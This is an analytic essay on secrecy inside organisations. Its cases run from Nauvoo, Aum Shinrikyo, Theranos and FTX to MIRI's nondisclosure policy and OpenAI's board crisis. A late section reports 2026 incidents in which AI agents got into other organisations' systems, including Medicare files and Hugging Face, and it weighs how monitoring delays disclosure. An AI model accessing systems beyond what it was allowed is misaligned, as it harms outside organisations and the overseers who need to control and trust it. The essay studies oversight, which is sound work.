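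Smith introduced the doctrine to a few people at a time, and they pledged to keep it confidential. Many were appalled. Brigham Young, who later led the church, said that it made him desire the grave for the first time in his life. Overcoming such a shock together gave people a good deal in common. University of Virginia research on early Mormon marriage describes how an informal group called the "quorum of the anointed", many of whom Smith had already married to one another or to himself, turned a private practice into a shared one at the centre of church government. This is close to what Simmel expected of a shared secret. The secrecy extended to Smith's own household, where his wife Emma approved of four of the marriages for a time but probably did not know about all of them.

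When rumours spread, leaders issued denials that condemned "polygamy" and "spiritual wifery" but did not mention "celestial" marriage, their own term for the practice. On 26 May 1844 Smith complained to an audience that he was accused of "having seven wives, when I can only find one". The critic faenrandir calls this a plain lie in *Critique of Hales Thou Shalt Not Lie Denials of Polygamy*. FAIR defends the church, and its *Criticism of Mormonism/Websites/MormonThink/Polygamy* replies that Smith was answering a charge of adultery and did not regard his marriages as adulterous. On this reading he was paltering, or misleading without lying. Either way, listeners outside the circle would have concluded that he had one wife.

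William Law, Joseph Smith's second counsellor, defended him in 1842 by swearing an affidavit against John C. Bennett, a former ally who was publishing accusations about Smith's private life. Later Smith's brother Hyrum lent Law the written revelation on plural marriage. In an affidavit quoted in the Joseph Smith Papers' *Minutes, 10 June 1844*, Law said that he took it home, showed it to his wife and returned it the next day. On 7 June 1844 he and other dissenters published the *Nauvoo Expositor*, in which they accused leaders of teaching such doctrines secretly and denying them openly. According to Law's journal, quoted in Today in Mormon History's *175 years ago today* (2019), they printed 1,000 copies and posted 500 at once.

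A few days after the newspaper appeared, Smith's secretary, William Clayton, wrote that Law was angry because Smith had refused to seal him to his wife for eternity, on the grounds that Law was an adulterer. The Joseph Smith Papers' *Introduction to State of Illinois v JS for Adultery and Fornication* cites this account. It may explain why Law published, but it doesn't show whether he was right.

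The city council investigated the people making the claims rather than the claims themselves. In proceedings reproduced by BYU Studies, Smith proposed to start by purging the council of the newspaper's editor, and a mechanic testified that the Law brothers had brought him counterfeiting dies to repair. According to the Joseph Smith Papers' *Revised Minutes 17 June 1844*, Hyrum Smith told the council that the revelation concerned former days and "had no reference to the present time". The council declared the newspaper a nuisance, and the city marshal's men destroyed the press. This gave the Smiths' enemies a legal case against them. A mob killed both Smith brothers on 27 June while they were in jail at Carthage, Illinois, awaiting a hearing.

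Joseph Smith left no agreed successor, and the church split. The largest group followed Brigham Young to Utah, where plural marriage continued. By 1847 at least 196 men and 521 women had entered plural marriages. Smaller groups followed other claimants, and in 1860 some of them united under Smith's son. That church, which Smith's widow Emma joined, denied for generations that Smith had ever practised polygamy.

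### Aum Shinrikyo

Shoko Asahara, a yoga teacher, founded the group that became Aum in 1984. He taught that only harsh spiritual training under his guidance could save people from the hells after death. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *AUM SHINRIKYŌ TIMELINE* puts Aum's peak membership in Japan at perhaps 10,000. About 1,100 of them were renunciants, who had left their families to live in its communes.

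Aum Shinrikyo's first known secret was the accidental death of a member in autumn 1988, during exercises that its leader, Shoko Asahara, had ordered. The leaders covered it up. Shuji Taguchi, who had helped with the cover-up, lost faith and decided to tell the public, so disciples murdered him on Asahara's orders. Asahara justified the murder by teaching that it saved Taguchi from the bad karma he would have earned by harming Aum. In November 1989 disciples killed a lawyer who was investigating the movement, along with his wife and baby son. From 1990 members with scientific training tried to make biological and then chemical weapons in hidden laboratories. They released sarin, a nerve gas, in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing seven people, and on the Tokyo subway on 20 March 1995, killing thirteen and injuring thousands.

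Ordinary members of Aum had heard of sarin, but most didn't know that their own movement was making it. Asahara mentioned it in sermons from 1993, and members sang songs praising it. He also claimed that Aum's enemies had sprayed it on the commune, so when newspapers reported traces of sarin nearby, believers already had an explanation. Each part of the organisation hid its activities from the others, and many people even in the upper ranks seem not to have known how large the weapons programme was. Senior disciples competed for Asahara's favour, which made them readier to propose new victims, so they did not act as a check on him. Members who fled risked kidnapping.

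Two days after the subway attack, police raided the communes. Several senior members confessed, and 80 to 90 per cent of members left. Accountability came entirely from outside the group. Courts tried 189 people, according to World Religions and Spirituality Project's *HIKARI NO WA TIMELINE*, and sentenced thirteen to death, including Asahara.

*Hikari no Wa* (Baffelli 2012), a study based on interviews with former Aum members and the group's publications, describes how Aum first denied everything, then stopped protesting in public after Asahara's arrest. Some members who remained never accepted the evidence and still blamed a state conspiracy. Asahara had always said that the state was persecuting them, so they took the exposure as confirmation of his teaching. Others accepted that the crimes had happened and used his doctrines to justify them.

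### Theranos

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in California in 2003. She told investors that its machine could run a wide range of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In a March 2018 complaint, the US Securities and Exchange Commission said that the company had used its own device for only about 12 of the more than 200 tests it offered. It ran the others on commercial analysers, some of them modified, or sent them to outside laboratories. Investors had put in more than $700 million.

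Holmes and the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, knew most of this, while employees knew parts of it. John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who exposed the company, describes in *Bad Blood* (2018) how Holmes kept chemists and engineers apart, even though they were building the same machine. The clinical laboratory had one room for commercial analysers and another, behind a locked door, for Theranos devices. When a state inspector visited in December 2013, Balwani told staff not to enter or leave the second room, and the inspector never saw it.

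Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, recent graduates who were among the most junior employees, saw the devices fail quality checks and reported the problem. Shultz wrote to Holmes in April 2014, received a contemptuous answer from Balwani and resigned. His grandfather George Shultz, a former US secretary of state, sat on the board and believed Holmes. Cheung also resigned, and in September 2015 she wrote to the federal agency that regulates laboratories. Both talked to Carreyrou, as did the former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff. Carreyrou's first article appeared in October 2015.

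At first, the exposure brought many employees closer together. Carreyrou reports that at a company meeting after the article, Balwani led several hundred of them in chanting an obscenity that included Carreyrou's name. In January 2016 regulators found that the California laboratory posed an immediate danger to patients. Theranos later voided two years of results from its devices. It had about 800 employees in mid-2016, dismissed some 340 that October and another 155 in January 2017, and dissolved in September 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the counts concerning patients.

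### FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried owned most of FTX, where customers bought and stored cryptocurrency, and most of Alameda Research, a trading firm. FTX promised to keep customers' assets safe but let Alameda spend them, and by November 2022 about $8 billion was missing.

Three of Bankman-Fried's colleagues pleaded guilty and testified at his trial in October 2023: Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, and the programmers Gary Wang and Nishad Singh. Some had known more than others. Wang had written code that let Alameda's account fall below zero when other customers' could not, but Singh said he had understood the size of the debt only in September 2022. Another developer, Adam Yedidia, testified that he had noticed a debt of about $8 billion that summer and asked Bankman-Fried about it. Bankman-Fried told him the company was no longer bulletproof but could repair the position in time. Yedidia, an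 old friend, carried on working. He was outside the inner circle but had seen evidence of the secret, and he interpreted it as harmless because he trusted Bankman-Fried.

On 2 November the news site CoinDesk published details of Alameda's balance sheet, which relied heavily on a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, and on 8 November FTX stopped paying them. Semafor reported that most of the legal and compliance staff resigned that evening. The next day Ellison told Alameda's employees about the customers' money, at a meeting one of them secretly recorded. When asked who else had known, she named Bankman-Fried, Singh and Wang. The team running FTX's charitable fund resigned together on 10 November, and the company filed for bankruptcy on 11 November. Many employees had kept their own savings on the exchange.

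| Case | Who knew | How the secret came out | What members did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nauvoo | About 110 participants and some other leaders | Dissenting insiders printed it | Split; the largest faction kept the practice |
| Aum | Asahara and some senior disciples | Police raids, then confessions | 80 to 90 per cent left; the rest split 12 years later |
| Theranos | Holmes and Balwani; laboratory staff knew parts | Former employees told a reporter and regulators | Many rallied at first, but the company closed within three years |
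| FTX | Bankman-Fried and three colleagues | A leaked balance sheet set off withdrawals | Many resigned within days |

### Who stays

People who have given up a great deal for a group may defend it because leaving would mean admitting that their sacrifice was for nothing. Aum's membership figures fit this well. Baffelli reports that the group had about 500 renunciants and 600 lay members by April 1998. If it began with 1,100 renunciants and 8,900 lay members, it kept about 45 per cent of its renunciants and 7 per cent of its lay members.

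The comparison has weaknesses. Renunciants were probably already more devout before they joined a commune, so the sacrifice may reflect their commitment rather than cause it. They also had practical reasons to stay. Baffelli's interviewees had cut ties with their families and left their jobs, and for some of them the difficulty of leaving outweighed everything else. Others felt bound to the only people who had been through the same thing.

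FTX fits the idea worst. Its employees had invested years of work and often their savings, and many left within a week. One difference is that they could see that their money had disappeared, whereas a police raid could not show a renunciant that Asahara was wrong about the next life. Theranos lies between the two. In October 2015 its employees could still hope that the machine would work, and they chanted. By 2017 most had lost their jobs, and whether they still believed was no longer in question. Catholics in parishes with scandals made a similar distinction when they stopped taking part but kept their belief in God.

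Commitment to an organisation can also turn people against its leader. Law had risen almost to the top of his church, and George Shultz's grandson had family reasons to keep quiet. Both were strongly attached to what their organisations claimed to be, and this seems to have made what they discovered harder to excuse.

### Splitting and surviving

Baffelli notes that new religious movements that commit violence and lose their leader, such as the Peoples Temple, tend to disappear. Aum survived and changed its name to Aleph in 2000, but its members kept disagreeing about whether Asahara was still their spiritual leader. In March 2007 Fumihiro Joyu, Aum's former spokesman, left with about 200 people and founded Hikari no Wa ("Circle of Light"), which rejects Asahara. Joyu was an odd reformer, because he had denied Aum's crimes on television in 1995 and later served a prison sentence for perjury.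 Only 60 or 70 of those who left with him were renunciants, about a tenth of Aleph's total.

Aleph and Hikari no Wa have dealt with Aum's past in opposite ways. When Baffelli wrote, Aleph's website did not mention the events of 1995. Hikari no Wa published members' memoirs and in 2011 set up a committee of outside observers that included people who had campaigned against Aum. Despite this openness, Baffelli judged its recruitment efforts unsuccessful. It had around 30 resident members and 200 lay members in Japan in 2011. Former Aum members told her that the hardest thing to accept was that they no longer possessed the only truth, which had been a large part of Aum's appeal.

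In its annual review of threats, *内外情勢の回顧と展望*, Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency doubts that the break was sincere and says that Joyu's group remains under Asahara's influence. It counted about 1,600 members across all the successor groups in January 2025. The agency's job is to watch these groups, and Baffelli declines to endorse either its view or theirs.

The successors have also attracted people who were never deceived about the attack. More than 860 people joined in the decade to 2023, according to Jiji Press' *Aum Shinrikyo Successors Continue to Gain New Young Members*. Aleph is believed to have hidden its name while recruiting, so some may not have known at first what they were joining. But a woman interviewed in Time's *Why Japan's Terror Cult Still Has Appeal* knew of the link to the gas attack when she joined after 1995. She joined because she was afraid of dying and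 liked the promise of reincarnation, and left when a new law required members to fill in forms for the government.

The identity of Aleph's leader is in dispute. In July 2025 the security agency named Asahara's second son as the group's de facto head, The Japan Times reported. He has since sued the government over an attempted inspection of his home and says he has never been a member, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader’s 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026).

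Neither company split in this way, but that doesn't show employees are less loyal than believers. A congregation can carry on in a rented room with whatever its members give. Theranos needed a laboratory licence and FTX needed deposits. Regulators revoked the licence and customers withdrew the deposits, whatever the staff thought. Theranos had plenty of cohesion in the month its collapse began. Whether an organisation survives exposure is therefore a poor measure of its cohesion.

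The Nauvoo split also had more than one cause. Joseph Smith was murdered and had several possible successors, so the church might have divided even if he had not secretly practised polygamy. The factions did not divide neatly into those who accepted the secret practice and those who objected to it. James Strang, who won many followers after 1844 partly by opposing polygamy, secretly married a second wife in 1849 and travelled with her while she was disguised as his male secretary.

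### What the overseers saw

Theranos's board included two former secretaries of state, a former secretary of defense and several retired military officers. One of them, General James Mattis, testified in 2021 that he had not known the company was testing patients' blood on other firms' machines, which a 22-year-old laboratory worker could see every day. The directors learned about the technology mainly from the founder, Elizabeth Holmes, so they could not easily check her account. They also could not overrule her, because her shares gave her nearly all the votes.

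FTX's leaders had few overseers to deceive. John Ray, who took over the company in bankruptcy and had earlier managed Enron after its collapse, told the court in November 2022 that many firms in the group had never held a board meeting. He also found that Bankman-Fried had encouraged staff to use self-deleting messages. Investors had contributed about $1.8 billion without insisting on a functioning board.

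Nauvoo complicates the argument for informing overseers, because some of them knew about plural marriage and still did not act as a check on Joseph Smith. Hyrum Smith had read the revelation on plural marriage to the church's high council, and he sat on the city council that condemned the Nauvoo Expositor, the newspaper that disclosed the practice. Several city council members already shared the secret, and Joseph Smith presided over the council when it judged the people who revealed it.

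Theranos's history suggests that an informed board can fail too. Carreyrou reports that in 2008 two executives warned a director that Holmes was exaggerating the company's revenue prospects. The board decided to replace her, then changed its mind after she talked to the directors for about two hours. She later dismissed both executives. The directors had the information and, at that time, enough power to act on it, but they had no other source to consult before accepting her explanation.

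### Amundsen at Madeira

All four cases are famous because leaders hid something serious and it came out, so they are not a representative sample of concealment. In a contrasting case, the leader of the Norwegian expedition to the South Pole hid the purpose of the voyage from most of his crew.

Roald Amundsen had raised money to explore the Arctic and borrowed the polar ship *Fram*. In September 1909 he heard that two Americans claimed to have reached the North Pole, and he secretly decided to go to the South Pole first. He told his brother and a few of the ship's officers. Everybody else, including most of the nineteen men who sailed in August 1910, thought the ship was going round Cape Horn to the Arctic. In *The South Pole* (1912), Amundsen recalls that the crew wondered why they were taking nearly a hundred dogs through the tropics when they could have bought some in Alaska.

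On 9 September 1910, at Madeira, Amundsen called his crew on deck, told them the real plan was to go to the South Pole, and asked each man by name whether he would come. By Amundsen's account, they all said yes. He and four of them reached the Pole on 14 December 1911.

Unlike the leaders in the other cases, Amundsen disclosed the secret himself, at a port where the men could still leave the ship, and before the decision had put them in any new danger. The new plan also offered them a share in a historic first. It isn't certain how freely they consented, because each man answered in front of his shipmates, a long way from home, and the account comes from the leader who had deceived them. But their later conduct is consistent with free consent, since the expedition's serious quarrel was about something else. In September 1911 Amundsen set out for the pole too early, turned back in extreme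 cold and drove ahead to camp, leaving two men to struggle in hours later. One of them, Hjalmar Johansen, rebuked him in front of the others, and Amundsen removed him from the polar party.

Followers do not always take it well when leaders reveal a secret themselves. In 1850 the apostle John Taylor, who had several wives, publicly denied in France that his church practised polygamy. Two years later its leaders in Utah openly announced the practice. T. B. H. Stenhouse, a missionary who later left the church, reported that the British mission expelled 1,776 of its roughly 31,000 members in the first six months after the news arrived. Some of them would have been removed anyway, since the mission regularly expelled inactive members. Still, these converts had joined a church that assured them the rumours were false, and some had emigrated to Utah believing it, whereas Amundsen's crew had been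 at sea for only a month when he told them they were going to the South Pole.

Amundsen's success with his crew did not help the people who had paid for the voyage. He had kept the plan from the explorer Fridtjof Nansen, who had given up his own claim to the *Fram*, and from the Norwegian parliament, which had voted him money, because he feared that they would stop him. His brother released the news only after the ship had left Madeira, so the backers, unlike the crew, had no chance to refuse.

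## Testimony and incident records from AI organisations

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley, California, announced that it would stop publishing most of its research. MIRI was trying to work out how people could safely build AI more capable than themselves. The announcement gave its donors more warning than Amundsen gave his backers, who could not object to his change of plan because they didn't know about it until he had sailed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of MIRI's founders, later invented the fictional world of dath ilan and its secretive Keepers.

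### A policy of not publishing

In *2018 update our new research directions*, Soares (2018), then MIRI's executive director, called its policy on research results "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

He worried mainly that an idea for making AI safe might also help others make it more powerful, and that nobody could tell in advance which ideas would do so. He wrote that researchers had begun to shy away from thoughts they hadn't yet checked for danger. Researchers reported thinking more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everybody knew that nothing would leave the room. The new policy let them show an idea to colleagues first and consider later whether outsiders should see it. He also thought that outsiders had got little from MIRI's half-finished theories, so explaining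 them was a poor use of time.

Soares also listed drawbacks, which he expected to be substantial. MIRI would find it harder to recruit, outside scientists would have less to criticise, and donors would have less information for judging whether the work deserved their money.

This was a deliberately shallow secret, and the announcement meets much of Sissela Bok's test because Soares publicly defended the practice to the people it would exclude. Donors who disliked it could stop giving. But Soares also warned of "potentially very long delays" before any release, so donors had no date for seeing the work they had funded.

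Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) quoted Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, who thought MIRI's decision to withhold its research was useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences of doing so. It has generated very little such data. In 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on the research that had most excited its leaders, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update* it was turning towards policy and public outreach. Outside critics might have spotted the trouble sooner, or the problem may have been too hard for anyone, whether or not the work was published. An outsider would need to read the unpublished work to decide between these explanations.

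### Colleagues who could not ask

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017, before the announcement. Her account, Taylor (2021), *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, also covers the Center for Applied Rationality, a neighbouring nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques. She describes secrecy between colleagues. Researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, because anyone with a secret project might then have to admit to having one. Instead, they were to describe their work to an executive, who would connect people with similar projects.

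If ten researchers follow such a rule, the executive has to notice every case in which any of the 45 possible pairs might have something useful to tell each other. Leo Szilard complained of the same problem on the bomb project. Everybody at MIRI knew that secret projects existed, but researchers weren't supposed to find out even whether a colleague had one. Letting people answer "I can't discuss it" would have protected the ideas almost as well.

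The rule is odd for an organisation whose director wanted closed doors so that colleagues could talk more freely. Secrecy towards outsiders can easily lead to secrecy between colleagues, though it doesn't have to, because each person who hears an idea might repeat it.

Taylor's sequel, *Occupational Infohazards* (2021), takes its title from a word for information that does harm by spreading. Its best argument is that MIRI's staff and donors couldn't hold its leaders accountable. MIRI asked a great deal of them because of what it claimed was at stake, but kept the information they needed to judge those claims secret on the grounds that it was dangerous. The information they needed to assess the danger was also secret, so they could only take the leaders' word for it. Bernard Williams criticised "Government House" utilitarianism on similar grounds.

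Taylor recalls Soares telling her that the pieces needed for artificial general intelligence were probably already public, declining to give details because they would be dangerous, and encouraging her to work it out herself. She took him to be hinting that MIRI's leaders knew how to build it. Soares replied that he hadn't meant to call this likely, and hadn't expected either of them to come up with a workable design. If Soares is right about the conversation, Taylor read too much into a secret, as Simmel said people do, and she could hardly check her interpretation with a colleague.

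Taylor had a psychotic episode in October 2017 and spent one to two weeks in a psychiatric hospital. She believes that MIRI's secrecy contributed, along with the frightening scenarios her job required her to think about. She had also taken psychedelic drugs. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger, answered that a social circle hostile to MIRI and that circle's drug use better explained her illness and several others. He admitted that he did not have hard evidence for all of his points. Taylor disputed his account, as did two other people it covered who had also been ill. Whichever account is more accurate, one person's illness can't show how a secrecy policy affects staff in general.

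Readers of the forum where she posted could vote on both accounts. Her post had more than 200 points before Alexander replied. By the time she wrote the sequel, her post had fallen to 61 points and his reply had 382. Few of the voters can have known what went on inside MIRI, so the scores mostly reflect whose account they found more convincing.

Soares wrote that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that he felt misunderstood and that the two had regularly miscommunicated before she left. In a later exchange, he remembered that researchers had asked for closed projects, that there had been endless discussion about how much to keep private, and that he had told people to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor remembered that leadership had imposed a rule at a meeting and that she had objected to it. Both may be sincere. They agree that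 MIRI had closed projects before it announced its policy and that Soares acted as some kind of go-between, and a written rule would have settled most of their other differences.

### Two concealments at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Four of the six board members voted to remove him: Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave no examples. Staff asked for examples over the next few days and got almost nothing.

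More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the directors reinstated Altman and resigned. He returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats.

The directors accused Altman of concealing things from them, then withheld their grounds from the staff. Employees didn't know of the alleged concealment until the announcement, which only asserted it. But they all knew that the board had reasons and wouldn't give them, so it isn't surprising that they reacted to the board's secrecy.

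Employees could not tell from the board's silence how strong its case was, but they may have inferred that it had no evidence. According to the unravelling argument, a board with strong evidence would show it, so a board that shows nothing probably has nothing. This assumes that disclosure carries no risk, but directors who publish accusations may face a lawsuit or expose the executives who confided in them. A board with a strong case may therefore stay silent, as may one that receives cautious legal advice. In this case, Sutskever had written the directors a 52-page document, though whether it proved much is a separate question.

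The letter is also a poor measure of how far employees trusted Altman. Many of them were about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at around $86 billion, and a collapse would have cost them a lot of money. Microsoft had offered them jobs. They were also under pressure to sign because their colleagues would see whose names were missing. Unlike the crew of the polar station, they could leave whenever they liked, which gave them power over the board that members of a more closed group wouldn't have had.

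Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, is the clearest example of someone who wanted Altman back without thinking him candid. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports her testimony that he was at times deceptive with her and others. She still wanted him to stay and pressed the directors for a fuller justification, because she was afraid the company would fall apart. Although she knew more about Altman's concealment than nearly anyone who signed the letter, she also objected to the directors withholding their reasons.

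The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the review but not the full report. The summary attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that Altman's conduct had not required it. Employees who had asked for evidence in November 2023 therefore received another conclusion instead.

### Agreements not to criticise

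In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in *Vox* that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, left without signing and said the equity he expected to lose made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth.

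Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he hadn't known about the threat to do so, and that it embarrassed him. Piper then published company documents that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity and carried his signature. The signature doesn't prove that he knew, since executives sometimes sign papers they haven't read closely, but it makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

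Within about a week of the first press report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and released them from the ban on criticism except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other. Press coverage prompted OpenAI to change a practice that no director or regulator had stopped.

The agreement was effective as concealment because those who signed it were forbidden to mention it. Outsiders who didn't know that former employees had promised to keep quiet could mistake their silence for contentment, when it was no evidence either way. Anyone who judged OpenAI before May 2024 by how seldom its former staff complained made this mistake through no fault of their own. Public criticism from that period came disproportionately from people prepared to risk a lot of money, who may have been angrier or richer than the average leaver.

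### What the witnesses swore

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He alleged that they had betrayed its charitable purpose to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland in the spring of 2026, and several people involved in Altman's dismissal described it under oath.

Sutskever testified on 11 May. According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), he had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, and had discussed it with Murati "for a long time". At the directors' request, he had prepared a document accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that he believed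 the company was losing trust and productivity as a result.

Toner testified on video that the decision had no single cause, and that the directors had spoken of "a pattern of behavior" in Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley also described the decision. The opening of *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) attributes the phrase "toxic culture of lying" to a former director it does not name. Murati said her concern was Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person".

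Murati and Sutskever compared what Altman had told each of them, and by their account this turned a private grievance into a case for dismissing him. These executives drew together because they thought Altman was keeping secrets from each of them, which is close to the reverse of Simmel's inner circle.

The most specific allegation came from Shivon Zilis, another former director, who said the board had "voiced extreme concern" that OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without any real communication with the board. Her claim is easier to check than one about a pattern of behaviour, because it concerns whether OpenAI told the board about a single release beforehand.

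Altman told the court that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he also said that he was not trying to deceive the board, that there had been misunderstandings, and that he was unaware of some of the specific accusations. His defence is partly about intention, which distinguishes concealment from bad communication, so he and the directors could agree on everything he failed to tell them and still disagree about whether he concealed it.

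Three days after voting to dismiss Altman, Sutskever signed the letter demanding his return and publicly expressed regret for his part in the affair. He testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, and in 2026 he stood by what he had written about Altman. By his account, he still thought the accusation was true, but acting on it had become too damaging to the company. If so, OpenAI's staff saw him apparently abandon his case against Altman and had no way of knowing that he still believed it.

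### A verdict about dates

On 18 May the advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, adopted its finding. Tom's Hardware's *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* gives the time limits as three years for the claim about the charity and two for unjust enrichment. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *Musk loses case against OpenAI* that the jurors decided Musk had known as early as 2021 about the conduct he was complaining of.

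The jury therefore never considered whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed the nonprofit's mission. It also didn't decide whether Altman had been candid with his board in 2023, because no claim concerned that. OpenAI's lawyer said the finding confirmed that the suit was an attempt to sabotage a competitor. Musk called the finding a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Musk is right that nobody ruled on the merits, but that doesn't mean he would have won.

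The time limit bears on concealment because people who half suspect that someone is misleading them, but accept a reassurance, can lose their right to sue while they wait to be sure. Musk testified that he had waited because he believed Altman's reassurances, and that only Microsoft's $10 billion investment in 2023 convinced him that the charity was gone. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had known of plans for a for-profit company since 2017 and had wanted one himself. The case therefore depended on how much had allegedly been hidden from him, and when he found out.

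### Witnesses with something to gain

Nearly everyone who testified against Altman had a reason to want him discredited. Sutskever and Murati both run companies that compete with OpenAI. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats when he returned. Zilis works for Musk and is the mother of four of his children. Musk's company, xAI, also competes with OpenAI. Altman had his job to protect. Bloomberg Law's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Under Fire at OpenAI Trial* (2026) reports that Musk's leadership was attacked too, so the witnesses weren't all serving the side that called them.

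Some of the testimony went against the witness's interest, which makes it more believable. Sutskever said his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, and disgracing the chief executive shortly before a planned share sale would have cost Sutskever money. Parts of Murati's testimony helped each side.

Agreement between witnesses is weaker evidence if they learned the same things from one another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a witness is twice as likely to call Altman deceptive if he habitually misled colleagues as if he didn't. Five such witnesses, each relying on separate experiences, would multiply the odds that he did so by 32. If all five were repeating one person's story, the odds would only double. The real figure lies somewhere between. In an earlier deposition, Sutskever said that most of the screenshots in his document had come from Murati, and the directors relied on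 that document, so these are not independent discoveries. Zilis's evidence about ChatGPT adds more because it concerns a different event.

News reports can misstate even sworn testimony. The *Khaleej Times* reports that Murati said Altman was "creating chaos", while Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that she said this about Musk. The full recording would show whom she meant, but readers of only one article would not know that the reports conflict.

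Several of Altman's closest colleagues had stopped trusting his word by late 2023, the directors acted on this, and they failed to persuade the staff. These points can be taken from the trial with some confidence because both sides accept them or documents from the time confirm them. They are useful evidence about trust inside an inner circle. Whether Altman deserved the distrust is still disputed, and the jury's finding does not help resolve it.

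### When AI agents got out of bounds

The 2026 incidents raise a different problem, because the developers sometimes didn't know what had happened. In several cases AI agents, which are programs that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, got into other organisations' computer systems. The table gives the dates on which people learned of this. A dash means that no date has been established.

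| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When others were told |
|---|---|---|---|
| An OpenAI agent accesses Medicare files in Australia | 18 June | August | 10 September, to the government |
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's detailed report on 26 August |
| Anthropic's models breach three organisations during tests | From April | By 30 July | 30 July, to the public |
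| Google incident | – | – | Google confirms it after a press report |

Medicare here is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government heard about the access 84 days after it took place, but OpenAI could have concealed the incident only after discovering it. If OpenAI discovered the access on any date in August, most of the delay came before the discovery. A discovery on 1 August would mean that OpenAI took 44 days to discover the access and 40 to report it, while a discovery on 31 August would mean 74 days and 10 days.

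Late discovery and late disclosure need different remedies. A company that discovers problems late needs better monitoring, since it can't report what it hasn't noticed. If it already knows and delays telling anyone, it needs a stricter duty to report, because better monitoring would not make it disclose sooner. The distinction also affects how harshly the Australian government should judge OpenAI. In the terms Mayer and colleagues use, taking 74 days to notice suggests a lack of ability, while staying silent for 40 days would raise doubts about integrity, unless the company spent that time finding out what the agent had done.

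Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers, announced the July attack before OpenAI had identified its own agents as the likely attackers. The *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates that identification to 20 July, a week after the attack ended. If that date is right, the public knew of the attack for four days before OpenAI knew that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI published the detailed report 37 days later. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports on the same day, so readers don't have to rely entirely on OpenAI's account.

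Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced its three breaches itself. Anadolu Agency reported in July 2026 that they had occurred during misconfigured security tests dating back to April. The earliest was between 91 and 120 days old when the public heard of it. Without the date on which Anthropic first noticed the breaches, we can't tell how long it knew about them before announcing them. Its announcement is still better evidence of openness than Google's confirmation of a story the press had already published, which shows only that Google chose not to deny it.

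Diane Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy fits the weeks before discovery fairly well, because an agent's activity can sit unread in a log without anyone intending it. But a developer also chooses how closely to monitor its agents, and one that would rather not know what they are doing can save money on monitoring and then truthfully say it was unaware.

### Counting what companies report

An incident that a company reports about itself very probably took place, because the admission is embarrassing and draws further scrutiny from regulators. The details are less certain, since the company chooses them. Such reports are also a bad guide to which company is safest. For example, one developer might have 10 incidents in a year, notice eight and report them all, while another has 20, notices six and reports three. The public sees eight incidents against three, and may well conclude that the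 second developer is more careful. If customers and officials punish companies by the number of reports, they will punish the first developer for finding and reporting more of its incidents.

The dates in a company's report also don't show who in the company knew. "OpenAI learned of it in August" could mean that an engineer saw something odd in a log, or that the chief executive read a finished investigation. Suppose an engineer noticed the Medicare access on 3 August and the executives heard on 28 August. Of the 84 days, nobody knew for the first 46, the news took another 25 to reach the executives, and for the last 13 the executives had the authority to tell the Australian government but had not yet done so. Only those last 13 days could be concealment by leaders. If an executive had instead heard on 3 August and told the engineer to keep quiet, the concealment would have lasted 38 days,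 and the published dates would be the same.

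## Governing AI projects that keep secrets

The dates a company publishes can't show who inside it knew about an incident, but a rule can name in advance whom the company must tell. The rule needs to be specific because an AI developer may hide several kinds of information from several audiences, and it can easily use a good reason for secrecy in one case to justify it in all the others.

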